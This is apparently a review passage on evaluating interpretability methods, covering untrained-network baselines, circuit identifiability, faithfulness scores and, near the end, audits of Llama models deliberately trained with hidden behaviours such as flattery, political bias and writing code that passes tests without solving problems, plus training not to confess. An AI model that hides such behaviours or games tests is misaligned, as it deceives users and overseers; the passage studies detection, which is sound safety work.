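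Kumar and colleagues present no internal evidence of fracture in language models. They did not change a language model's weights or compare it with a better-organised model that behaves the same way. The inconsistencies also have other possible explanations. For example, replacing words in a sentence, unlike replacing numbers, conflicts with keeping it grammatical. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error, and Kumar and colleagues accept that its arithmetic may have become unified, but they add that the fracture may remain hidden. Without an internal measurement, both success and failure would fit the hypothesis.

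Later work challenges the idea that gradient descent always produces such disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred network's wiring, retrained its other weights and got partly symmetrical neurons. They also removed duplicate neurons, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons became more orderly. The best number of layers depended on the picture. They scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull, so weights that have almost no effect also raise the score.

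Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a study that shares two authors with the skull paper, changed the training instead. A second network tries to compress the first one's activations, and the first network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × compression error

The penalty made the neurons more regular in a network that drew a butterfly. On division modulo 97, it made a transformer generalise to unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as weight decay alone. This speedup is the best evidence so far that orderly representations have a practical benefit, although it concerns only the speed of learning on one small task. The penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to order.

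For language models, however, the most direct recent evidence suggests a coherent organisation. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of words and roles to GPT-OSS-20b, and it also predicted word-role pairings left out of the fitting. If the model had separate mechanisms for "scientist" as subject and "scientist" as object, a formula fitted without the first pairing should not have predicted it. Arithmetic was the exception, and other researchers have reported that language models do arithmetic with collections of tricks. A model may therefore be well organised in one respect and fractured in another.

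### What each kind of test can show

A probe may decode a feature that the network does not use, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks researchers to state which feature they mean and whether they are claiming that a probe can decode it or that the network uses it. Successful decoding can also imply little about whether the network has a coherent model. For example, a probe could usually identify the taxi's junction from the shortest-route network, but that network's compression score was only 0.10.

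Interventions test whether a network uses a representation. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, which showed that the network used the representation, but not that the network updated it by general rules. Detours and new tasks test whether the network's knowledge holds up in unfamiliar conditions. A failure can't show which part went wrong, and it may come from the fine-tuning rather than the original network. A success applies only to the changes the researcher tried.

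### Coherent by whose standard?

Researchers could judge whether a network has a coherent model without using human concepts, by adapting the definition of a state used for the taxi networks. They would put two histories in the same state whenever the network allows the same continuations after both. Every network has some model by this definition, even if it needs a separate state for every history, so researchers would also have to count the states for the standard to be useful. A network that needs only four states for a million routes is consistently tracking something. The count does not require a street map, but it does depend on how far ahead researchers look and how small a probability they treat as zero.

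Such a network could still have an inaccurate internal map of the city. To find out, researchers need the real map for comparison, and they must decide which differences matter. For example, a network can treat two Othello boards with the same legal moves as equivalent when predicting the next move, but doing so may cause errors when it predicts later moves or counts discs.

Defining fracture without human concepts is harder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it as a gap between representations that agree on observed data but disagree under intervention. This definition doesn't depend on what looks tidy, but researchers still have to choose the interventions. In the brightness example, the first formula is better for brightening the whole picture and the second for changing one side, as in a wink. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that compression is not enough, because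 the shortest description of a skull might leave out the ability to wink. Researchers can therefore measure consistency from a network's behaviour alone, but they can't judge how well organised the network is until they decide which changes should be easy to make.

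## Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation of a network can fit everything researchers looked at and still be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass.

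The paper then analyses a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing would. A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activations still reflect its input, and a word like "awful" suggests that a review is negative. Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction have all produced similar results on untrained networks.

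### Comparing with an untrained network

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate: a simplified model of the network, fitted to a limited number of observations. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. An explanation e then has an average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

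where D measures the difference between the two answers. The researcher also names an alternative that could have produced the same result, such as a network of the same design with random weights, and applies the same method to B random copies. The chance of doing as well by luck is about

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

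In the paper, this test used 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for sentiment on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Guessing was therefore far too easy a comparison. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers and the test could have missed a small difference.

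The result also depends on which alternative the trained model is compared with. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers kept the vectors for each token and randomised only the layers. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors and about 0.38 after the random layers. The probe did significantly better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones, so the trained layers had added some information about location, but the token vectors already contained much of it.

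### Several explanations that fit equally well

Random copies can't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two hidden units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Either unit alone gives the right output when the other is set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all match the network, and preferring the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. The same test on B rules out {A}, so only {A, B} remains.

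Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations have this property. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or and checked every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits gave all the right answers without the rest of the network. The researchers then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

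They also started from two different algorithms for exclusive-or and swapped activations to look for neurons that carried out the steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons. The median number of explanations, counted as labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

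These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ in one connection count as separate explanations. But the two algorithms do conflict, and both scored perfectly on the swaps, so the swaps did not show which was right. Méloux and colleagues studied only tiny networks, and it isn't known how many competing explanations would fit a language model.

### What failure looks like

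An explanation fails the untrained-network test if it scores about the same on copies of the network with random weights as on the trained network, however high the score. The equivalent test for a circuit compares it with a random set of the network's parts that is the same size as the circuit.

A simple rival method can also do as well as the explanation, as counting words did against sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts.

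A false explanation stops matching the network on new inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that searched for inputs on which published circuits diverged from the full model, and found some. Measuring average agreement on familiar prompts would not have revealed them.

Repeated runs should give the same explanation, whether the researcher changes the random seed, the settings or the wording of a prompt. Barez and colleagues measure the last of these from the effect s of removing a part:

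consistency = 1 − variance of s / average of s²

If removing a part lowers the model's score by 3 on one wording and by 1 on another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 5, so consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If removal lowers the score by 2 on one wording and raises it by 2 on the other, consistency is 0. The part matters in both examples, but in the second, an explanation that gives it a fixed role is wrong.

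Interventions test whether a part is necessary and whether it is sufficient:

necessity = 1 − performance without the part / normal performance

sufficiency = performance with only the part / normal performance

In the network with two copies of its input, unit A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. An explanation also fails if removing random parts of the same size does as much damage as removing the chosen part, or if removing the chosen part harms unrelated abilities as much as the ability being explained.

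The remaining test is to use an explanation to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with different goals to play an open-world game, and had language models explain the agents' choices. Another language model turned each explanation into five predictions about what the agent would do if the game state changed in a certain way. The researchers then made the changes and ran the agent.

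Explanations that nobody had checked claim by claim scored 0.96–0.99 for fluency, but only 14–18% of their predictions came true. Predictions based on a plain display of the analysis tools' outputs did slightly better, with 20% coming true. When the system tested individual claims on the agent before writing its final explanation, 46% of the explanation's predictions came true. These scores aren't fully comparable, because each explanation leads to different predictions and a modest claim may be easier to confirm. Kim and colleagues also warn that on familiar datasets, a language model can predict a network's answers from general knowledge, without using the explanation.

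### The faithfulness score of a circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the formula as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, and m(nothing) is that preference with every part ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 3.5/4.0 = 0.875.

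A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. If researchers replace activations with ones from a prompt that has the opposite answer, the fully ablated model might score −4.0. A circuit that still scored 3.5 would then have a faithfulness of 7.5/8.0, or about 0.94.

Ablation also changes the signals that reach the parts inside the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads researchers to choose worse circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. On one set of prompts, they measured how close each circuit's probabilities were to the full model's. On new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model.

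When four automatic search methods were tested on four language-model tasks, the circuit with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. The difference in behaviour within these misranked pairs was usually small, averaging 0.9–2.0 percentage points. These figures come from replacing activations with ones from other prompts. Replacing them with zeros raised the share of misranked pairs to 38–44% and the average difference to as much as 11.75 percentage points.

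Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because one score measures how close the circuit's output is to the full model's, and the other measures whether its answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary", and the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 51% is very close to the full model but answers wrongly. One that gives "Mary" 95% and "John" 5% answers correctly, though its probabilities are much further from the full model's.

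To test whether the replaced signals also contributed to misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. The better circuit then had higher faithfulness in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair, the experiment shows that replaced signals can cause misranking, but not how much of it they cause overall.

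### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Similar disagreements affect explanations that pick out words or other parts of the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine two common criteria for a chosen set of words:

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(chosen words only)

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without the chosen words)

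Here s is the model's score for its answer. Low sufficiency is good because it means the chosen words support the answer on their own, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the answer depends on those words. For example, if a model gives "awful plot, hardly charming" a score of 0.9 for being negative, two one-word explanations might compare as follows, using invented numbers.

| Explanation | Score for the word alone | Score without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
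|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "hardly" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Awful" is the better explanation by sufficiency, while "hardly" is better by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct. Removing "hardly" changes the score a lot because it leaves a compliment, but the word has little effect by itself.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until a researcher chooses which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. The reasons for these choices have to come from how the explanation will be used. For example, American lenders who refuse credit must give notice of their principal reasons. The form and purpose of that notice justify some of the choices in a procedure proposed by a bank but leave others open. Researchers should therefore expect several measures of faithfulness,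 but someone could pick a measure after seeing which explanation scores best on it. Fixing the measure in advance would prevent that.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can test explanation methods on networks whose workings they already know. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench provides partly artificial models with a specified circuit for each task. The MIB benchmark includes one model of this kind, trained on the indirect-object task (choosing "Mary" over "John"), alongside four ordinary language models.

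Mueller and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each method separated the known circuit's connections from the rest. For the ordinary models, they calculated faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and measured its average distance from 1, so lower is better. The last column below gives this distance for the same task in GPT-2 Small.

| Method | Known circuit | Distance in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
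| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (on activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching gave the best result in GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly there because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. Information flow routes, which compares one part's output with another's input without any intervention, almost matched attribution patching on the known circuit but did far worse in GPT-2. The columns concern different networks, so the results don't conflict, but they show that a method with a good faithfulness score in one model may not recover the right circuit in another.

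A second part of MIB swaps activations to test whether methods can find a particular variable. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice science question, swaps in Gemma-2 2B had the predicted effect an average of 88% of the time with distributed alignment search, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with selected sparse autoencoder features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods later did substantially better. But flexible maps can make even untrained networks appear to follow an algorithm, so these gains need to be compared with results on untrained networks before they count as progress.

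Scoring is easier on networks whose circuits are known, but these networks may be simpler than ones trained on ordinary text. Geng and colleagues found more misranking in the ordinary language models than in InterpBench.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

An auditing exercise tests whether an investigator can find a model's hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

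The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, sometimes had one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied plain texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

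In the three most successful cases, another language model produced a wide variety of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that used the model's internals did not beat the best questioning. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five of these tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty misled the investigator because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

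Part of the problem was how the investigator used its tools. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passed tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, which was a relevant clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the habit. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

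*Pando* (2026) separates the benefit of internal access from the benefit of asking better questions by controlling whether models explain themselves faithfully. When the models gave faithful explanations, questioning them matched or beat every internal method. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based attribution helped, but most other internal methods did not. Internal access also helped in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), where steering revealed bias in cases where a standard input test showed little. A different input test confirmed the bias, so the first test was inadequate, but the steering results had indicated where to look for it.

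An audit should be judged by its false reports as well as by the planted flaws it finds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model that saw only the predictions of 32 clinical models found planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that the researchers could not confirm when they checked. An investigator that reports everything unusual will find most planted flaws but be of little use to a hospital.

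Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily researchers can interpret models with planted behaviours depends strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, and says it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

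### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions, because researchers now often report only the measures and examples that suit their method.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the identified parts have a clear effect |
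| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Overlap between runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Loss of performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

In the network with two copies of its input, a circuit like {A} looks perfect until someone tests whether it is necessary. Reporting all five dimensions would expose that flaw. But the framework has no rule for weighing the dimensions, so it can't rank a stable but incomplete method against a complete but unstable one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may be arbitrary and that studies with people are slow and expensive.

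### Usefulness or full understanding

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. In the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. A complete account of a network might also have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow.

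The more ambitious view is that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which researchers should find. Supporters can argue that usefulness is known only for the situations someone has tested, whereas a correct account of the mechanism should also cover unfamiliar ones. The identifiability results are a problem for this view because researchers can't call an algorithm the true one unless the evidence rules out the alternatives. Pragmatists also face the statistical problem, since a test of usefulness without a baseline can give false positives too, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes.

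The right standard for an explanation depends partly on its intended use. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit {A} is enough to predict the output, but disabling A would not stop the network from outputting 1, because B would still produce the same output. A pragmatist who wants to control a network therefore needs much of the same evidence as someone looking for its true mechanism.
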